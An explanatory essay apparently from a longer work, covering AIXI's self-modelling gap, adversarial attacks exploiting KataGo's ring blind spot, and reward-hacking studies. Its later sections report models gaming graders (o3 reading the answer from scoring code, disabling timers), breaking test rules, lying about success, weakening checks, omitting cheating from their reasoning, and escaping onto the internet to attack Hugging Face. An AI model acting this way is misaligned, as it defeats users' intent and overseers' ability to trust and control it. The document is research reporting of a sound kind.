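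The choice of language also affects the measure Υ, which uses the same weights. AIXI has the highest score if the measure and the agent share a language. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when measured in a different language, a result that Leike and Hutter headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid". They also showed that, for some choice of language, a policy of doing nothing scores very close to the maximum.

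Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI gives some probability to the truth, and a single act of disobedience would reveal it, but AIXI never disobeys because the expected loss of reward is too large. Researchers can make it explore more, but only by having it take actions that it knows are very likely to lose it reward or be dangerous. Bensinger's opponent Xia meets a version of the same trade-off when he suggests showing AIXI a simulated hell before it starts work, so that it will expect to return there if something destroys its body. A fear strong enough to keep AIXI away from every anvil would also keep it from learning which of its fears are unfounded.

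### Agents that fit inside their own worlds

The most developed way to give AIXI a place in its own hypothesis class uses a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if the program can consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, so the oracle avoids paradox by answering such queries at random. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program also outputs each with equal probability, and neither answer is wrong.

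An AIXI with access to such an oracle is the same kind of machine as the environments it considers, so those environments can include worlds that contain it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that a program can approach the answers of some reflective oracle in the limit. The program keeps revising its estimates, which eventually converge, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended the proof from sequences of zeros and ones to larger alphabets.

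Wyeth combined the oracle with joint prediction in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It plans only one step ahead and treats its later actions as something to predict, so it can learn that a radioactive room will make it misbehave. But it may also distrust itself without good reason. In an example he calls "sink or swim", an agent that swims very well is on an island and wants to reach another one. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, ordinary AIXI jumps in because its plan includes swimming. Self-reflective AIXI has never seen what it does in the water. If it gives itself a 40% chance of choosing to swim, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays on the island and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would do nearly as well as possible, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

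Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a larger theory along similar lines. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable class of universes, which includes all computable ones, can also contain the agents that reason about it.

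### What kind of fault this is

An AIXI that drops the anvil makes an error of belief. It plans perfectly given its beliefs, and its objective is not at fault, since it wants as much reward as possible and a crushed processor earns none. In the vase example's test, Robot A changed course when its owner told it where the vase was. But nobody can give AIXI the corresponding fact about its processor, because no hypothesis in its class states it. Wyeth's engineers can at most lead it to a false belief with similar consequences. From the outside, AIXI might look as indifferent to its own survival as an agent whose objective gives survival no weight.

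AIXI's perfect score on Υ doesn't contradict this. The measure covers only environments that receive the agent's actions from outside, so it excludes any world that can crush the agent's processor and change its choices. Intelligence in this sense means doing well across a given class of worlds, and even unlimited intelligence doesn't guarantee doing well outside that class. Pinker's objection therefore fails for AIXI, at least for blunders that depend on something the machine cannot represent.

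It is less clear how much this matters for real machines, because nobody can build AIXI and the anvil story assumes a computer that could not exist. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which one can't immediately work out how to build an engine. In their view, Meulemans and colleagues have addressed AIXI's inability to see itself as part of its environment. There is still a gap between the ideal agent and anything that runs on a real computer.

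Wyeth, who calls himself an AIXI enthusiast, no longer thinks that AIXI theory can directly address the problems of agents with limited computing power. An agent that can compute everything at once has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. It also never has to decide what to think about, which is the decision that the robot that planned only a few steps ahead got wrong.

Current systems also differ from AIXI in the feature that causes the anvil problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, predict actions and percepts together. This makes them closer to joint AIXI than to the original. Their training text also contains many descriptions of computers breaking and programs stopping as a result, so they don't have to learn from rewards that a crushed processor computes nothing.

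Two of AIXI's weaknesses depend less on its unlimited computing power. Any learner that updates by Bayes' rule can have a gap in its hypothesis class, and Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian agents in general. AIXI's definition specifies the limits of its hypothesis class, but a trained network has no such definition, so people have to search for its gaps, as they did with the Go program KataGo.

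## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that misjudges simple positions

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than the best humans. It also loses regularly to an opponent that human amateurs can beat, because it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo plays to win, so these losses are failures by its own objective.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

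### Learning by self-play and search

KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search then tries the plausible moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and produces a better judgement than the network's initial estimate. KataGo plays millions of games against itself using this search. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search rated best and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

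In the choice rule, U is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The network's estimate of who will win serves as P, and the search does the maximising.

### The ring

KataGo goes wrong when its stones form a closed loop around a few enemy stones while the opponent surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, but it treats the loop as safe and plays elsewhere until the opponent captures the whole loop.

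Suppose the inner group has 6 liberties and the loop has 10, none of them shared, and the opponent fills one of the loop's liberties each turn. KataGo can play elsewhere four times and still win the race if it then starts filling the inner group's liberties. A person can work out by counting that a fifth move elsewhere loses the loop, even though the opponent won't capture it until eleven moves later, including both players' moves.

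A search could also find it by reading eleven moves ahead. But no search can follow every line, so the network's estimates largely determine which ones it follows. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a standard formula for programs of this type. The search next tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimated value of the positions reached through the move, and *p* is the probability the network gives the move. The search has tried the move *n* times and all moves together N times, and *c* controls how much the search explores.

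Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gives a quiet move elsewhere a *p* of 0.9. That move's Q stays at 0.95 because the network rates the loop as safe. The move that begins the rescue has a *p* of only 0.002 and a starting Q of 0.90. If these are the only two moves, the search tries the quiet move about 1,400 times before it tries the rescue once. Even then, it evaluates the rescue with the same mistaken network.

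More accurate estimates would change KataGo's move without changing its objective, so the error is not a mismatch of objective. It is harder to say whether it is one of belief or planning. KataGo has the rules and the position of every stone, so it already has all the facts, like the robot that planned only a few steps ahead. A complete search would expose the danger. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the program has to rely on an estimate of who will win, and that estimate is wrong for rings. The error is therefore a false belief, though one that unlimited planning would correct.

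### Training an opponent to find the weakness

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the ring problem by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the strongest version of KataGo, so the researchers started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

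The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked mainly when KataGo did no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and repeated the training, and the next attacker discovered the ring trick. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72%.

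This attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. But it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacker, forming a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had some reason to expect self-play to remove such cycles from a game like Go as players improved.

People can copy the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, did so against several programs. *Human games* records his wins over KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a top bot on an online Go server.

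### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already begun the first in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. They later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker never beat the defended program. But after the researchers retrained the attacker against it, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy.

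Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information.

Wu added positions from the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

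The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, given a modest amount of search. The ninth attacker still beat the ninth KataGo in 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker trained outside these rounds won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had given some protection. The training may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the ninth KataGo lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from.

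For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board mostly from small neighbourhoods. They estimated that the new program reached the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games.

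| Version of KataGo or similar program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
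| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Further ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Further ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh ring attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares in the last column include all of an attacker's earlier training. The figure for the vision transformer is so high because that program had little training. Retraining the attacker against it took less computing power than training the program did.

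More search usually helps KataGo, but an amateur needs very little search to avoid these losses. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against the attacks almost every time. Against a ring, the amateur only has to capture the small group inside it in time.

### Why the gap exists

Wu thinks KataGo's network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it has two "eyes", which are enclosed spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Players can often tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false. But when a group forms a loop, stones that look disconnected at an eye may be connected around the loop, so an eye that fails this test can be real. People also get this wrong at first, but Wu says they usually understand it soon after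 someone explains it.

Wu had also suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. The vision transformer was a direct test of this, and its failure is evidence that convolution is not the whole explanation. It misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where no ring can be very large.

The type of network may still matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and tested it in games that started from 24 positions already containing rings. The original attacker won 24% of these games against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and most of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well until someone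 trained a new attacker against them.

The best-supported explanation is that rings are very rare in self-play. Two copies of the same program have no reason to build them, and if both misjudge a ring, neither will exploit the other's mistake. According to a comment in *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developers began to start a few tenths of a percent of its games with rings on the board. Over the first two months, the network's predictions changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. The commenter infers that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games, too few for the network to learn a general method.

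Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents but did not test this. Results from Ju and colleagues suggest a broader cause. Their networks for 19-by-19 Go learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its ring games. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so training on any examples that seldom include them might leave the same weakness.

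Rarity explains why KataGo had the weakness but not why so many examples failed to remove it. Part of the reason is the order in which the network learns. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector wrote that KataGo had improved most in positions shortly before the capture, so an opponent could still exploit it by making the loss inevitable much earlier, and that the learning would take several generations of networks to work backwards from the capture. Another part of the reason is the number of different ring fights, which KataGo's developer, in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, calls combinatorially large. The developer adds that an attacker has little reason to look for a second kind after finding one that works.

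### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving. Its public training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games. In summer 2026 the project also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

Researchers do not seem to have published any test of a newly trained attacker against the 2025 or 2026 networks. Wu says in the undated Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. The new networks probably handle familiar rings well, but the earlier defended versions did too, so this gives little indication of how the new ones would do against an attacker trained to beat them. The change to transformers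 is not much reassurance either, because a trained attacker also beat the vision transformer.

### Nim, where the winning rule is simple

Self-play has trouble not only with rings in Go, a game nobody fully understands, but also with Nim, a much simpler game with a known solution. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, they can win by making every count even.

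| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column has an odd number of 1s, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, so there are two 1s in the fours column, none in the twos and two in the ones. The rule works for any number of heaps.

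Zhou and Riis trained programs like KataGo to play Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five heaps, the network eventually told winning positions from losing ones with 90% accuracy. With six heaps, it reached a little over 60%. With seven, its accuracy stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing, and its moves were hardly better than random. These were small networks that searched at most 100 times per move, so we can't infer much from them about exactly where larger systems would fail.

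One reason for the failure is that the winner in Nim depends on every heap. Part of a Go board still gives a good idea of who is ahead, but some of the heaps in Nim may give no information, so partly understanding the position doesn't help a program predict the winner. Self-play makes learning harder still, because training labels every position in a game according to who won. While both players are weak, many of these labels are wrong, and even a modest share of wrong labels can prevent a network from learning to tell odd from even.

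Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it can win from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. If a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a program can soon memorise the correct first move, which is to take one or both counters from the heap of 2, depending on the number of other heaps. Learning to judge every position that can follow would be far harder. KataGo is a champion against opponents who play normally, but it is not an expert, and the ring attacker wins by leading it into positions it misjudges.

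The journal Machine Learning published the Nim study in 2026. Riis says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* that impressive performance alone does not prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) examines what a network would need to use the rule. He proves that no network of one restricted kind, with few layers and a fixed range of weights, can play perfectly at every board size from the current position alone. One remedy is to show the network the previous position as well. If every column was even before the opponent moved, the network only has to find what the opponent changed and make the columns even again. In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million labelled examples, a network that received both positions learned to do this, while one that received only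 the current position did poorly. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks or how easily any network learns. The experiment used ordinary networks, but trained them on correct labels instead of through self-play.

The Nim programs and KataGo fail for different reasons. KataGo's training games rarely contained rings of stones until people added them. The Nim programs trained on ordinary positions from the game and still did not learn the rule that covers them all.

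### Whether a general reasoner would notice

It is a fair objection to treating KataGo as a model of every capable machine that KataGo and the Nim players are narrow programs, and that a general reasoner would lose to the ring once, work out why and avoid it from then on. The researchers tested KataGo with a fixed network, so it could not learn from one game to the next. Unlike the Go player that Müller and Cannon imagined, it also cannot think about anything beyond the board, such as whether its opponent has studied its weaknesses. A general system that could remember its games and reason about them in words would have a large advantage.

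But to avoid the next ring, a system has to learn the right general lesson from the last one. KataGo's training eventually included many rings, but what it learned from them failed on others that a person would consider much the same. Wu contrasts this with people, who often grasp the idea from a few examples. We would have to test whether a more general machine learns as people do, because language models can also be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. A player also can't learn from a defeat unless it can tell which move caused it, and the Nim programs lost many games without identifying their mistakes.

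KataGo is a clear counterexample to the broad form of Pinker's objection, that a system this good at a task could not make elementary mistakes in it. It gives less support to the stories he was attacking, because the machine in those stories outwits everyone who tries to stop it, whereas people can exploit a blind spot like KataGo's to win, as Pelrine did.

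## Language models that understand an instruction and still break it

KataGo keeps losing its rings, and nobody can explain the mistake to it in words. A language model can follow that kind of explanation, and it can usually work out what someone wants even when the request is badly worded. Critics of stories about dangerous AI can therefore point to real machines that understand people much as Pinker said an intelligent machine would.

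### Asking a model what it would do

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave the objection its modern form in June 2023, in a debate on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). She discussed an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they emit the carbon. She called this an example of "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that Loosemore seems to have coined. She said it is a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still not understand why they made the request. In another debate, she told Stuart Russell that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions (*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*).

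In a similar story from Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried this story on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives and not "to create unnecessary harm". He also suggested the strategy of the agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests, and GPT-4o rejected it because the game gave points only for chests.

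Thorstad concludes that Russell's story depends on an outdated picture of how designers give a machine its goal. If they had to write the goal as a simple formula, they could easily fail to rule out something terrible. But a machine that understands instructions as well as GPT-4o does not need a formula, and it is much less likely to exploit careless wording. Thorstad also expects systems with broader training to pick up fewer wrong goals.

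Thorstad accepts that some wrong goals will arise in AI systems and that developers will miss some of them, but he says the argument for catastrophe needs an extreme version of the problem. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal, but nobody would fear it. To justify fearing catastrophe, someone has to show that systems will give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or will value something else so highly that it outweighs the loss. Thorstad says that no known example of a misgeneralised goal comes close to this.

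That is a reasonable demand of the argument, but the conversation with GPT-4o does little to show how such a system would behave. Thorstad described the monstrous plan himself, and the model only had to recognise it as monstrous. The list of sensible strategies is slightly better evidence, because the model produced it before he mentioned tumours. But the model was still describing what it would do in an imaginary situation, not trying to cure cancer or earn a score.

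### Using what a model knows to set what it wants

Bensinger's reply to Loosemore, that a machine can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it, also applies to Mitchell's and Thorstad's arguments. Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, accepts this reply but thinks people have concluded too much from it. In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Herd, 2023), he argues that designers can use a machine's understanding to set its motivation, by "pointing" the part that chooses actions at a concept the machine has already learned.

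This would supply what Hibbard's 2001 design lacked, a route from the world model to the objective. Herd gives three examples:

- Developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. A limited number of ratings goes a long way, because the model already has the concepts that people use to rate answers.
- Developers build an agent around a language model and state its goals in ordinary language, including goals such as doing what a particular person wants.
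- In a proposal by the researcher Steven Byrnes, developers pause the training of a brain-like system and get it to think about a concept such as human flourishing. They then set the part that evaluates plans so that it gives a high value to whatever was active in the network at that moment.

All three methods depend on timing. Herd argues that deep networks learn gradually enough for developers to stop training when a system understands people fairly well but cannot yet overpower them. Earlier writers thought an AI might improve so suddenly that its builders would have to set its goals before it learned anything. Herd admits that the three methods would give only a loose match with human values, and that nobody knows whether the match would survive further learning.

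A bigger argument on the same subject had begun a few weeks earlier. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* claims that MIRI's researchers had warned of two difficulties and later remembered only one. The difficulties were writing down a function that rates outcomes roughly as a person would, and making an AI care about that function. Barnett thought that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should say so.

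Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who retold the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said that the first difficulty was everything Mickey's objective left out. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

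Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's essay that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguishes getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and says that MIRI always meant the second. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. Barnett answered that he had said MIRI expected trouble in producing a function that people could inspect and use, not that it expected superintelligences to misunderstand people. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its ratings when someone asks.

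The participants disagreed partly about who had said what, but also about how much the new ability helps. One pointed out that a program could just as easily phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Another objected that the person would be slower than the AI and lack the context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Bensinger asked for a specific way in which good language skills would make superintelligence safer, and someone suggested forcing systems to think out loud in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that this was a direction for research, one MIRI had explored, but doubted that it solved a major part of the problem.

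Another reply is that better understanding need not make training more likely to produce the right objective. A better world model makes human values easier to specify, but also rival objectives. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify "what the user wants" and 20 bits to specify "what gets a high grade", and training halves the chance of an objective for each extra bit. If both objectives score equally well, the second is about 1,000 times as likely. If a better world model takes 10 bits off each, the ratio stays the same. Real training may not favour simple objectives so neatly.

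Barnett was right that the older warnings poorly describe how language models usually behave. Restating his view a year later, he said that they generally carry out instructions as the user intended and rarely take them to a literal extreme. Yudkowsky had also expected language understanding to come late. In 2010, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", he replied "Well said". Machines have now understood English sentences for years and still don't have that kind of control. Barnett left open whether GPT-4 cares about human values, but another participant, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik thought the difficulty was making powerful models care robustly, even under much more optimisation. People can begin to test that robustness by giving models a task and a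 way to cheat at it.

### What o3 did, and what it said about it

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's stated measure in a way that the person who set the task did not want. The best-known study of whether models know they are doing this is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR evaluates what AI models can do, and had been giving them programming and AI research tasks. The study focused on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it acts.

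In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the correct answer in advance, then ran and timed o3's program. The program searched the running scoring code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined what it means for two results to be equal, so that any comparison with the correct answer would succeed.

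METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may also have given the model the idea. METR probably missed some cases, because when it compared its two detection methods on runs of an older model, each found hacks that the other had missed.

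METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were in line with what the user wanted, so it was not just answering "no" to every such question.

METR also tried adding instructions to a task in which o3 had to speed up some code. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to reward hack.

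| Addition to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With only 20 runs of each version, chance could easily account for a difference of two or three. But the numbers rule out a large effect from telling o3 not to cheat. METR warns that the Alzheimer's version was contrived and that o3 could probably tell, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

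*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, one of them adapted from METR's work. It also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often against instructions. But the models were quite sensitive to changes in the prompt, so METR's figures may not apply to other wordings or tasks.

### Three explanations for a broken rule

A model that cheats might know that the user would object and pursue the score anyway, which would be a mismatch of objective. It might instead believe that whoever set the test wants it to pass by any means, as in a puzzle where finding the loophole is part of the fun. That would be an error of belief, at least if the model's objective is to please that person. Or it might lose track of the rule during a long task. The three explanations predict different results when researchers question the model or change what it knows.

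| Test | Knows the user objects and pursues the score | Thinks the setter wants any pass | Loses track of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask afterwards whether the user would approve | No | Yes | No |
| State the rule clearly in the task | Little change | Cheats much less | Cheats less at first |
| Bring up the rule just before the forbidden step | Little change | Cheats much less | Cheats much less |
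| Teach it that the user wants one thing and the grader rewards another | Follows the grader | Follows the user | Follows the user while it remembers |

o3's ten answers of "no" fit the first explanation or the third. By themselves they don't prove that o3 had the user's wishes in mind while it was working, because the question may have prompted it to consider them for the first time. A comment in its program does show that it knew about the grader, since it says that the program should return the finished answer if it can find it and do the real calculation otherwise.

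The results with METR's added instructions are harder to explain as an innocent guess about what the setter wanted. Suppose o3 initially assigned a 60% probability to the setter welcoming a loophole, and that a setter who wants an honest solution is ten times as likely to write "do not cheat" as one who would welcome a loophole. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability from 60% to about 13%. If o3 had been trying to please the setter, its plans should have changed, yet the number of runs with a plan to hack stayed at 16. Forgetting is also a poor explanation, because METR looked at the first response, when o3 had only just received the instruction.

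Some cases fit the other two explanations. METR left one task out of its examples because it could not tell whether models that kept using forbidden operations were cheating or had forgotten the rule. In a task based on programming contests, agents often wrote code to read the answers from files that did not exist. The agents had a false belief about the files, but METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training.

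More recent evidence is also mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer. The rules say which systems it may attack. Every model AISI tested broke the rules in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. When asked later, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. This is plausible when the task itself is to hack, and METR had allowed for the same possibility.

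But AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. These are naturally occurring versions of the test in the table's third row, because the rule came up just before the model broke it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two examples. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. The second case is harder to classify, since the model may have believed that its exceptions were allowed.

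The models often wrote nothing about the cheating. A model can decide something without writing it down, so this doesn't show that they were inattentive. These omissions also limit how much developers could learn by making systems think out loud, as suggested in the argument with Bensinger. In 2025, METR and OpenAI checked a sample of o3's private reasoning and found that o3 openly discussed reward hacking in the flagged cases. A year later, AISI concluded that reading a model's reasoning was not enough to catch cheating reliably.

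The experiment in the table's last row is the most direct test of what a model pursues. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes the experiment, which was run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers trained o3 further to give it beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training progressed. A model that cheated only because it misjudged people's wishes would have done what they wanted once it had the right belief about them. This is one experiment on one model, but it uses the method suggested in the vase example, changing the model's beliefs and observing its behaviour.

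*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to measure by giving models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass these tests only by breaking the instructions. A pass doesn't settle why the model broke them, since it might reasonably suspect that the mistake is in the instructions rather than the tests.

Forgetting cannot explain the most persistent cases. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained full control of it. OpenAI removed their access in July 2026 after a crash. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero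 also cites an analysis by Transluce, another research group, of coding sessions with real users. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of an agent lying about its success or weakening the checks on its work. Those users had not set a puzzle, so a model had less reason to think they would enjoy a loophole.

The evidence of a mismatched objective is strongest for o3, and there are clear signs of one in some later models. The mismatch has an ordinary cause, which is that the user's instruction specifies one objective and the rewards the model received during training specified another. Many of those rewards came from programs that checked the model's work, and if cheating passed the check, training strengthened the cheating. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its score on METR's own tests. When it cheats on them, it is carrying over a habit that was rewarded in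 training.

Unlike the broom, which did exactly what Mickey told it to, o3 disregarded its users' instructions. It seems to have learned the wrong goal because it was rewarded for cheating, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Mitchell is right that a capable machine would understand the request, but o3 understood it on the graphics chip task and still did not comply.

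None of this is close to the catastrophe that Thorstad wants someone to argue for. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because o3 described its tricks openly and they usually broke the program in an obvious way. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, but it was still an attempt to pass a test. However, these cases show why Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence of how a model will act. According to METR, models say they would never cheat and then cheat. Rogero reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Someone who talked to such a model as Thorstad did could find nothing wrong with it.

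### Why some models cheat far more than others

Models differ widely in how readily they cheat. Of the five tested in *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, o3 cheated by far the most, followed by o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The other three, all Claude models from Anthropic, cheated less. AISI found that the kinds of cheating also vary widely between models.

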